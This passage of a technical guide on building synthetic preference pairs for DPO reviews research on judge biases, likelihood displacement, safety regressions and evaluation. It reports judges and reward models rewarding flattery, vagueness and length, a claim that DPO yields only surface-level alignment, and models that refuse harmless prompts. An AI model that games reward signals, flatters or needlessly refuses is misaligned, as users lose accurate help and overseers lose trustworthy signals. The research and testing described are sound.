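| SynPO, round 1 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| SynPO, round 4 | 34.0 | 22.8 | 32.1 | 31.4 |

Self-rewarding led after one round, but SynPO finished well ahead. A separate one-round test on 20,000 SynPO prompts gave Llama a win rate of 24.3 instead of 10.6, so the first-round figures may depend heavily on the set-up.

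Training directly on the seed data produced much of SynPO's gain. Fine-tuning Llama on the GPT-4 Turbo answers raised its win rate from 5.4 to 20.1. Preference training, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers preferred over the fine-tuned model's own, then raised it to 24.6. The total gain was 19 points, compared with 27 from four rounds of SynPO, so a developer with good seed answers should try this simpler method first.

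The choice of scoring model may matter too. Dong and colleagues filtered Mistral's pairs with a 0.4B-parameter model and Llama's with ArmoRM, an 8B reward model. Over the four rounds, Mistral's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 34.7 to 31.1, while Llama's rose from 51.9 to 55.7. They attribute the difference to the better filter, though the two models also differ in other ways.

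The Thomson pipeline also has a stage in which three open models rewrite each of a model's answers to follow a written constitution. A judge then discards rewrites that are outdated, evasive or vague, or that refuse to answer. This kind of filter is worth copying because a vague answer can comply with almost any principle.

### What wrong labels do

If a judge is right 80% of the time and labels 10,000 pairs, it will mark the worse answer as preferred in 2,000 of them. How much harm these errors do depends on whether they have a common cause.

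Suppose the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. One judge makes errors at random, while another makes errors only when the better answer is shorter.

| | Random errors | Errors from favouring length |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the better answer is longer | 4,000 of 5,000 | 5,000 of 5,000 |
| Right when the better answer is shorter | 4,000 of 5,000 | 3,000 of 5,000 |
| Right overall | 8,000 | 8,000 |
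| Pairs with the longer answer as chosen | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Both judges label 80% of pairs correctly. One makes random errors, so an answer's length doesn't predict whether it is chosen. The other is biased towards length and chooses the longer answer in 70% of pairs, so DPO can reduce its loss by making the model wordier.

The DPO loss shows what happens within a group of similar pairs. If a share p of them have the right label, and m is the margin of the better answer over the worse one, the average loss is

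−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

which is lowest at m = log [p / (1 − p)]. At p = 0.8 the best margin is 1.39, so random errors limit how strongly the model learns to favour the better answer, but it still learns to favour it. At p = 0.6, the biased judge's accuracy when the better answer is shorter, the best margin is only 0.41. If a judge shares a misconception with the model and gets every pair on some topic wrong, p is 0 and the loss keeps falling as the model moves towards the worse answers.

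Repeated judging helps only with random errors. If three independent verdicts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the number of wrong labels in 10,000 from 2,000 to 1,040. If the judge makes the same mistake each time, all 2,000 remain.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested label noise by flipping some of a model's verdicts on its own answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions and used GPT-5 as the standard. Before training, the model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. With no verdicts flipped, answer quality rose by 2.3 points over three rounds. When flips lowered the initial agreement to 80.6%, quality rose by only 0.3 points, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3 points.

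Most of that fall came from the model's decline as a judge. At 72.1% agreement, quality dropped by 12.8 points after the first update if the model kept judging itself, but by only 0.1 if the judge was frozen. Errors that began as random flips came to share a cause, because the same weights wrote and judged the answers. The range of agreement in which self-judging is harmful varies with the model and the task, so 80% isn't a general threshold. But the experiment is a good argument for keeping a frozen copy of the judge.

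### Features that judges overrate

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measures which surface features sway a judge, testing four reward models and three chat models. For each query, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to weaken it. They compared the two rewrites so that both versions had been through the same process. They used 100 queries per feature and took the majority of three human verdicts on each pair.

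The reward models favoured the more structured version, such as one with a list, in 89.5% of pairs. People liked structure about as much, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. The other features were more of a problem:

- Length: the reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people 33.7%.
- Jargon: the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.
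- Vagueness: the reward models preferred broad, unspecific answers about 61% of the time, and again disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs.

Chat models had similar faults. They disagreed with people most about length and vagueness, and they chose the more flattering answer 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Part of the cause seems to be the data that reward models learn from. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the collection used to train all four models. Annotators had picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Training can amplify slight tendencies like these. The experiments covered only single questions in English, and the researchers supplied the human judgments of vagueness.

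How often a judge prefers the longer answer doesn't reliably predict how much longer the trained model's answers will become. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used several reward models to label pairs for DPO. One of them, FsfairX, chose the longer answer in 63% of pairs, and a Gemma 2 9B model trained on its labels wrote answers 22% longer than before. A 70B reward model chose the longer answer in only 51% of pairs, but Gemma's answers became 26% longer. Developers should therefore also check how much longer the chosen answers are, and measure the length of the trained model's answers.

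### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Model judges often prefer their own answers to another model's. This preference is a bias only if their own answers aren't better, which is hard to establish for essays or chat. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check the answers. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

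Much of the self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer to another model's on a mathematics problem, and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time. Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task.

When Qwen's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still preferred its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. This can happen even when most of its self-preference is deserved. Suppose Qwen judges 1,000 pairs in which exactly one answer is right, and its own answer is the right one in 960 of them. If it prefers its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, about 97% of its self-preference is deserved, but it still prefers its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

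Some of those misses may occur because the judge can't solve the problem, in which case it might choose any model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these misses from self-preference by comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. If the rates were 60% and 50%, only the extra ten percentage points would count as self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares the judge with three other models that serve as a gold standard, though these may have biases of their own. It finds that answer style and the judge's post-training data influence self-preference.

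In self-rewarding training, one model writes and scores all the answers, so it can't undervalue another model's answers. The difficulty problem remains, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it in all four answers and then give all four a high score.

### When the judge is related to the data

Preference leakage is a bias in testing where the judge that scores a finished model is related to the model that wrote its training data, and rewards the style the two share. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned small models on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the small ones against each other.

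The leakage score is based on the difference between a judge's win rate for its own student and the average of both judges' win rates for that student, divided by that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the difference is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of these percentages for the two students.

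With Mistral 7B as the student, and GPT-4o and Gemini as the original data writers, the scores were:

| Relation between data writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The 23.6% score came from fine-tuning. When the large models only labelled pairs for DPO, the score was 5.2%, so a related model causes less bias when it labels answers than when it writes them. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the bias comes from style.

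GPT-4 Turbo wrote the seed answers that SynPO's improver learned to imitate and also judged the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which may have inflated the scores. The self-rewarding baseline trained on the same seed answers, so SynPO's lead over it is more trustworthy than either method's measured gain.

### Remedies and their evidence

Swapping the order of the answers addresses only position bias. If a judge always picks the answer shown first, its verdict changes with the order on every pair, so every pair counts as a tie and is dropped from the data. Swapping doesn't catch a judge that always picks the longer answer, because its verdict is the same in both orders. Chen, Wei and colleagues applied the swap throughout, so their results don't show how much it improved the labels.

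Having the judge reason at length before its verdict can reduce self-preference. In the same experiments, judges that wrote more reasoning preferred their own wrong answers less often. Li, Sun and colleagues tried a similar remedy on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that answer than wrongly rejected it. Reasoning reduced the gap only from 17.8 to 15.6 points, and with a debiasing prompt it was 18.3. A correction fitted to a separate held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

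Another option is a judge from a different model family. As a precaution against self-preference, the Thomson pipeline never uses a model from the judge's family to write candidate answers, but Chen, Parker and colleagues don't report a test of this rule. The leakage scores support it indirectly, since they fall as the judge and student become less closely related. However, judges from different families may have similar preferences, which could explain why the leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero even when each judged its own student. Changing families also won't remove a bias towards long or vague answers that most judges share.

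For those shared biases, a developer can retrain the reward model on counterfactual data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, some with extra ordinary examples, changed the reward models as follows, in percentage points:

| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people (95% interval) |
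|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The evidence is convincing only for vagueness and jargon. For structure, the reward models already agreed well with people, so there was little to correct. General accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. The study did not train a language model on the corrected labels, so the benefit for DPO is unproven.

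Shinoda and colleagues tested their remedy with DPO. They looked for neurons in a reward model whose activity rises or falls with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. They held those neurons at their median values while the model scored answers. This affects fewer than 2% of the model's neurons and needs no retraining. They then used the reward model to choose the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. The simplest alternative was a length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for Llama 3 8B after DPO.

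| Reward model | Correction | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| GRM (2B) | Length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| GRM (2B) | Neurons | 41.9 | 50.1 |
| FsfairX (7B) | None | 37.8 | 49.7 |
| FsfairX (7B) | Length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| FsfairX (7B) | Neurons | 39.5 | 51.2 |
| INF (70B) | None | 40.6 | 49.6 |

Editing neurons improved both the raw and length-controlled scores, and the small reward models then matched the 70B one. The length penalty gave the best length-controlled scores but lowered the raw ones. On Gemma 2 9B, editing neurons raised the length-controlled score by 0.4 points with GRM and 2.4 with FsfairX, but the raw score fell slightly with GRM.

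The neuron method may not always work by removing bias. With GRM, the share of pairs in which the longer answer won fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, but with FsfairX it stayed at 63%, even though the win rates rose slightly. When the length penalty was used with GRM, the longer answer won only 25.7% of pairs, which amounts to a new bias towards short answers.

A weaker penalty might avoid that, and it takes one line of code. A developer can have people label a few hundred pairs, count how often the labellers prefer the longer answer, and adjust the penalty until the reward model scores the longer answer higher about as often. If the model's rankings still differ from the labels on many pairs, length wasn't the main problem, and the developer can read those pairs to find out what was.

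## Training with DPO and checking that safety holds

DPO can make a model worse even when every label is right, because the loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's log-probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. Lowering the chosen answer's log-probability by 20 and the rejected answer's by 25 gives the same loss as raising the chosen answer's by 2 and lowering the rejected answer's by 3, but the first change makes the chosen answer about 500 million times less likely.

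*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 Medium trained for 1,000 passes over 100 pairs. The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected answers fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6, so the loss looked very good throughout. A thousand passes is far more than usual, but the chosen answers' average log-probability had already fallen by 33 by pass 100.

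### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities for all possible answers add up to one, so if both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives A a probability of 40% and B and C 30% each, and the only training pair prefers B to A. DPO's loss depends on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so it is about the same whether training gives A, B and C probabilities of 23%, 47% and 30% or 10%, 20% and 70%. B is about twice as likely as A in both cases, but in the second the model mostly answers C, which isn't in the training pair.

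Theory also gives a reason to expect this. DPO's underlying objective penalises the policy model for moving away from the reference model on any answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, which applies the penalty only to answers in the training data. The best solution to this weaker objective cuts the probability of every answer in the data, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% (1/e) of its original value, provided that some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. The loss does not rule out this outcome, though not every run will reach it.

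When training lowers one token's probability, the lost probability often goes to the token that was already most likely. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and a training step pushes down only the third. The gradient raises the other two tokens' scores in proportion to their probabilities, so one large step can change the three probabilities to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The second token loses probability even though the step didn't target it. DPO pushes down the rejected answer's tokens in this way after the two answers in a pair diverge, and the effect can spread to the chosen answer because the same weights produce both.

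*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that squeezing gets stronger when the rejected answer is already improbable, which is another reason to avoid absurd rejected answers. In image captioning, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that plain DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on a single token, and attributed this to rejected answers that were too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones.

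### When refusal training reduces refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to the fall in the chosen answers' probability. It is harmless if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one. To show that it can also be harmful, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

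This happens because a model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the model's final activations. A DPO step moves the activations along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", with the first number measuring denial. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is (−1, 2). Moving the activations by that amount changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +4. If the three words started with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, they end at 24%, 0.02% and 76%. "Yes" becomes more likely because the subtraction removed the denial that "No" and "Never" had in common.

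Razin and colleagues then tried to make two aligned chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model ranked refusals above other answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma 2B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

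To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues proposed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With H⁺ for the sum of the final-layer activations over the chosen answer's tokens, and H⁻ for the same sum over the rejected answer's,

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

Two identical answers have a CHES score of zero, and a higher score means more displacement. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs, ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the chosen answers' probability fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict this drop. The raw score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer, so they used a length-corrected version for filtering.

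Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards giving the chosen answer a higher probability, prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.

The high-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two compliant answers. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit by labelling each answer as a refusal or not and keeping only the pairs with one of each. This matters for gently steered data because a low steering strength keeps the two answers similar, and an aligned model may refuse a harmful request at both strengths. The small gap that suits general data could then produce the kind of pair that caused the damage here.

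### What later work confirmed and changed

Later experiments suggest that the remedies should be used only when displacement is doing harm. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on UltraFeedback, which consists mostly of ordinary requests. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
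|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.73 |
| Plain DPO | 9.37 |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by a CHES filter | 8.13 |
| DPO on the 50% kept by a CHES filter | 6.16 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 4.25 |
| DPOP, which penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability | 4.53 |
| DPO, then fine-tuning on the pairs with the smallest gaps | 14.42 |

The first three remedies all scored below plain DPO. Pang and colleagues don't describe tuning each one separately, so the table may understate how well they work. Still, the result fits Razin and colleagues' own view that displacement is often harmless in general training. The last row is Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, which applies DPO to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, then fine-tunes on only the chosen answers from the other 7,387 pairs. Computing CHES scores to filter 60,000 pairs took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors,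 longer than the 40 minutes of training.

DPO can damage abilities the preference pairs don't cover, even when the chosen answers stay about as probable as before. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4B Qwen model on 549 synthetic pairs about financial filings, using a DPO loss averaged per token with a fine-tuning term added. In most pairs, GPT-4o-mini had created the rejected answer by shortening the chosen one and removing its numbers and dates. The chosen answers' probability barely changed, and more than 96% of the margin between chosen and rejected answers came from suppressing the rejected ones. Over eight runs, accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from filings, 3.52 points at writing tool calls, and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories, a task missing from the pairs. Yuan ran no comparison without the fine-tuning term, so the experiment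 doesn't show whether the term reduced the damage. *ECHO* (2026) reports that such a term failed to prevent a collapse in the variety of words a model uses.

Changing the loss isn't guaranteed to help. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 19 variants with plain DPO on school mathematics, using a 1.5B model and five runs each. DPOP scored 3.85 points higher than DPO, but no variant's lead was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which divides β by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its original one. If a chosen answer becomes half as likely, its β doubles, which resists a further fall. SquaredPO reduced displacement on a summarisation dataset and performed about as well as DPO, but that isn't evidence about refusals.

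### Answers from one model or several

Preference pairs can also fail on safety because of where their answers came from. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, fine-tuned six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of general and safety data, then ran DPO on seven sets of pairs. All the sets used the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Each model then answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that scored 5.

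| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, ranked by a reward model | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
| Eleven models, ranked by a reward model | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Six small models, ranked by a reward model | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
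| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| A larger model's answer over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Human-chosen answer over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest rate in every column. Preferring a stronger model's answer to the model's own gave rates about four times as high on average. When the researchers made pairs from general prompts instead, the source of the answers hardly affected scores on five multiple-choice tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

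Wang and colleagues argue that answers from different models are too easy to tell apart. When GPT-4o's answers were used as the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier separated chosen from rejected answers with hardly any overlap. The model being trained could fit the labels by learning to recognise each source's style, without learning what makes an answer safe. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. Pairs it could barely separate also gave worse results, probably because their safety signal was weak.

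Attempts to find the shortcut failed. Wang and colleagues took the pairs in which the preferred answer was human-chosen, which had given an attack success rate of 51%, and tried three corrections. Matching the average lengths gave 49%, removing formatting marks gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%. With 100 test prompts, these differences from 51% are all within the margin of error. Style may still be the cause, but nobody has identified which stylistic feature is responsible.

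The labels could also be part of the problem, because answers in the three worst sets were labelled by their source and no judge checked them. The models had already had some safety training, so some of the answers marked rejected may have been refusals. Comparing only the three sets that a reward model ranked is a fairer way to measure the effect of outside answers. The average rates for those sets were 14%, 22% and 28%.

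Even that difference depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues also counted answers without a standard refusal phrase. By that count, the eleven-model pool did best or tied for best on all six models, averaging 36% against 54% for the models' own answers. Phrase-matching misses refusals in unusual words, but the three sets labelled by source did worst on both measures. The results table omits the models before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the bad pairs made them less safe or just failed to help.

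The study didn't include steered pairs. Both answers in a steered pair come from one model, which should help, but strong opposing prompts can make the answers just as easy to separate. Steered pairs are also labelled according to how they were made, so a judge needs to check them, especially the safety pairs.

### Whether DPO only adds a shift

If DPO makes a model safer, the change may be shallow. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) claims that DPO mostly adds one steering vector to the model's activations, and so teaches it to behave as if it held certain values without believing in them.

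Their argument starts from the scoring rule behind the "No" and "Never" example. The difference in log-probability between two candidates for a single next token is h · (e⁺ − e⁻), where h is the final activations and e⁺ and e⁻ are the candidates' vectors. The DPO gradient therefore pushes h along e⁺ − e⁻.

They tested the idea by training Llama 2 7B with DPO, keeping the token vectors frozen and β at 1. For each new prompt, they measured how far training had moved the final activations, and averaged these shifts into one vector. The individual shifts pointed almost the same way as the average, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. The second-largest singular value of the matrix of shifts was less than a tenth of the largest, so one direction dominated. Subtracting the average vector from the trained model's activations almost restored the original behaviour. They also added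 a preference vector to the original model, which made its answers less toxic and better rated, up to a point.

This is good evidence that, in their set-up, much of DPO's effect on the final activations was a shift common to all prompts, but it doesn't prove that DPO always works this way. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the formula holds only where two answers first diverge, and that different pairs have different candidate tokens, so the formula doesn't imply one common direction. The common direction was found experimentally, in models trained with a β ten times the usual value. A cosine similarity of 0.94 also leaves about 12% of each shift's squared length in other directions, and that remainder could contain what is specific to a harmful request.

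Every test in *D-STEER* scores what the model writes or where its activations lie, so the experiments don't measure beliefs or values. Subtracting a vector can reverse a behaviour, but this doesn't show that the behaviour was insincere, because a value the model relied on everywhere might also correspond to one direction. Raina and colleagues also didn't compare their results with ordinary fine-tuning, which might produce a similar shift. A small, uniform shift may not be enough to keep a model safe on disguised requests or in long conversations, so developers have reason to test these as well as plain requests.

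### What to log during training

Reward accuracy can be nearly perfect while a model's behaviour stays the same. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained a 1.7B Portuguese model on its own refusals and harmful answers in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. Reward accuracy reached about 1.0 and the reward margin reached 1.03, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four it had been trained on.

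The chosen answers had even become more likely. Their average implicit reward was +0.85, which at β = 0.1 means an increase in log-probability of 8.5, or about 5,000-fold. But a refusal that started with a probability of one in a million would still reach only 0.5%. The training metrics measure only the two fixed answers in each pair, not the answers the model generates for users.

A falling chosen reward is still a useful warning. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found that a positive chosen reward was a better guide to good checkpoints than the reward margin or reward accuracy. Menezes and colleagues' result shows that a positive chosen reward isn't sufficient on its own.

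A developer should therefore set aside a few hundred pairs and about 50 plain prompts before training. Every 50 steps or so, they can record reward accuracy and the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected answers on those pairs, as well as the length of the model's answers to the plain prompts. Tracking the log-probability of correct answers on unrelated tasks also helps. In Yuan's experiment, it fell by 0.15 per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for sorting queries. Ranking the tasks by loss in accuracy gives the same order.

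| Warning sign | Likely reading | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy passes 0.95 within a hundred steps | A surface feature separates the answers, as with fixed opposing prompts, or the pairs are simply easy | Read the pairs, then reduce the contrast or vary the prompts |
| Reward accuracy stays near 0.5 | The labels are close to random, or training is too weak | Repeat the label check, then raise the learning rate |
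| The chosen answers become less likely | Likelihood displacement | Read new answers to see what replaced them. If they are worse, remove pairs with two answers of the same kind, then try a fine-tuning term |
| Both metrics look good, but new answers don't change | The chosen behaviour is still too rare to appear | Fine-tune on the chosen answers before DPO |
| New answers keep getting longer | Length predicts the label | Drop pairs with very unequal lengths |
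| Correct answers on other tasks become less likely | Training is damaging other skills | Use an earlier checkpoint, or mix in examples of those tasks |

Measurements should use the numerical precision at which the model will run. Yuan's margin was about 7 in the 4-bit format used for training, but about 3 when the same adapter was used with the uncompressed model.

### What to test afterwards

The starting model and the trained one should answer the same test prompts under the same settings, so that any difference comes from training.

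Sixteen prompts are far too few to test for harmful compliance. A model that complies with 3% of harmful requests has a 61% chance of passing a 16-prompt test, but only a 0.2% chance of passing one with 200 prompts. If compliance has risen, the developer should first look for pairs with two refusals, and for rejected answers that were safer than the chosen ones. The developer can also concentrate training on the opening words, where a refusal and a compliant answer usually differ. POET, a method from *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), does this by cutting both answers to the length of the shorter one. Compared with plain DPO, it raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% on Mistral 7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% on Llama 3 8B.

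If DPO still doesn't work, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals may. Menezes and colleagues switched to it after three failed attempts with DPO, and their final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests.

A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so needless refusal needs its own test. *DOG-DPO* (2026) uses XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts include many that sound dangerous, and counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. If needless refusals rise, the training data probably need more ordinary requests. When general examples made up only 10.6% of Menezes and colleagues' fine-tuning data, an early version of their model refused half of 34 harmless prompts. Raising that share to 48.7% cut the refusal rate to 23.5%, and adding more helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests cut it to 11.8%.

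Scores on reasoning tests should be reported separately, because the average can rise even when one score falls. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised Mistral 7B's average over six tests from 55.8 to 56.8, but its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 38.5 to 30.5. The same training raised Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score from 47.5 to 52.5. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, so chance may explain part of Mistral's drop. If a larger sample confirms a loss, it is worth trying an earlier checkpoint or a gentler method such as MixDPO, which left Mistral's score at 38.5.

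Before changing the training, the developer should read the failed answers, because the scoring may be wrong. Yuan's extraction score seemed to fall to 61.6% midway through training, but the model had mostly written section names differently, such as "1" for "Item 1". Counting those as correct raised the score to 98.8%. Menezes and colleagues found that four of the six answers their phrase-matching test flagged as unsafe were refusals in unusual words. Their judge model also refused to score two of the six safety questions in another benchmark, whatever the answer, and the software left those questions out of the average without warning. A safety report should therefore give the number of answers scored beside every percentage.

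## Testing steered pairs against human labels and simpler alternatives

The usual evidence for synthetic preference pairs is that they beat UltraFeedback, as pairs from SSO and ICON² did with DPO. But UltraFeedback is an older synthetic dataset, so these results don't compare synthetic pairs with human labels. Language models wrote its answers and GPT-4 labelled them, and the title of the paper that introduced it includes the phrase "scaled AI feedback". Even so, papers sometimes describe it as annotated or manually collected.

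Comparisons with human-labelled pairs usually changed the answers as well as the labels. Liu, Bai and colleagues' prompted pairs beat human-labelled pairs on safety, and so did a model's own ranked answers in *More is Less*, but in both cases the human-labelled pairs contained different answers. Comparing the labels alone would require people to label the same answers as the synthetic method.

### How CAPS builds pairs around a written criterion

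A larger comparison with human labels comes from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*. Their method, CAPS, addresses an ambiguity in ordinary preference labels. If the chosen answer cites its sources, explains them more clearly and is also longer, the label doesn't show which of these differences DPO should reinforce. CAPS therefore starts from one written criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and builds pairs around it:

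1. A model writes user queries in which the criterion might matter, usually ten per criterion.
2. Several models answer each query at different sampling temperatures, giving 20 answers.
3. A judge model scores every answer from 1 to 10 for how well it meets the criterion. In a separate call that doesn't mention the criterion, the judge scores the answer's overall quality. Each score is the median of three attempts.
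4. A filter drops queries for which meeting the criterion doesn't improve overall quality.
5. A second filter drops pairs whose difference in quality has little to do with the criterion, and a ranking picks the best of the rest.

For step 4, answers that score above 7 on the criterion form one group and answers that score below 7 form another. With b⁺ and b⁻ for the two groups' average overall scores and s for their pooled standard deviation, the effect size is

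d = (b⁺ − b⁻) / s

and CAPS keeps the query if d is between 0.5 and 2. If the answers that cite sources average 8, the others average 7 and s is 1, then d is 1 and the query stays. If the query asks for a poem, citing sources won't help, d will be near zero and the query goes. The upper limit removes queries where the difference is too obvious to teach much.

For step 5, write A for the gap between the two answers' criterion scores and B for the gap between their overall scores. The attribution ratio is

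AR = A / max(A, B)

CAPS drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6 and ranks the others by AR × B. That product is the smaller of the two gaps, so the ranking favours pairs where the chosen answer is clearly better on both scores.

| Criterion gap A | Overall gap B | AR | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | Kept, with a ranking score of 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | Kept, with a ranking score of 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | Dropped |

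One of the published legal pairs has the score gaps shown in the top row. A painter's unregistered studio can't repay a loan, and the question is whether the lender can pursue the painter personally. Both answers correctly say yes, but the rejected one relies on a rule for registered companies. The overall scores were 9 and 7, and the criterion scores were 9 and 5.

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the criterion caused the preference. DeepSeek-V3.2 gives both scores, so a polished answer may score higher on the criterion just because it is polished.

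### How CAPS compares with human-labelled pairs

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with DPO on CAPS pairs, and separately on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. They made 20,000 CAPS pairs for the four general tests in the table, 2,000 for the medical test (HealthBench) and about 6,000 for the two tests of Chinese law (PLawBench and MSLR), and trained a separate model on each set.

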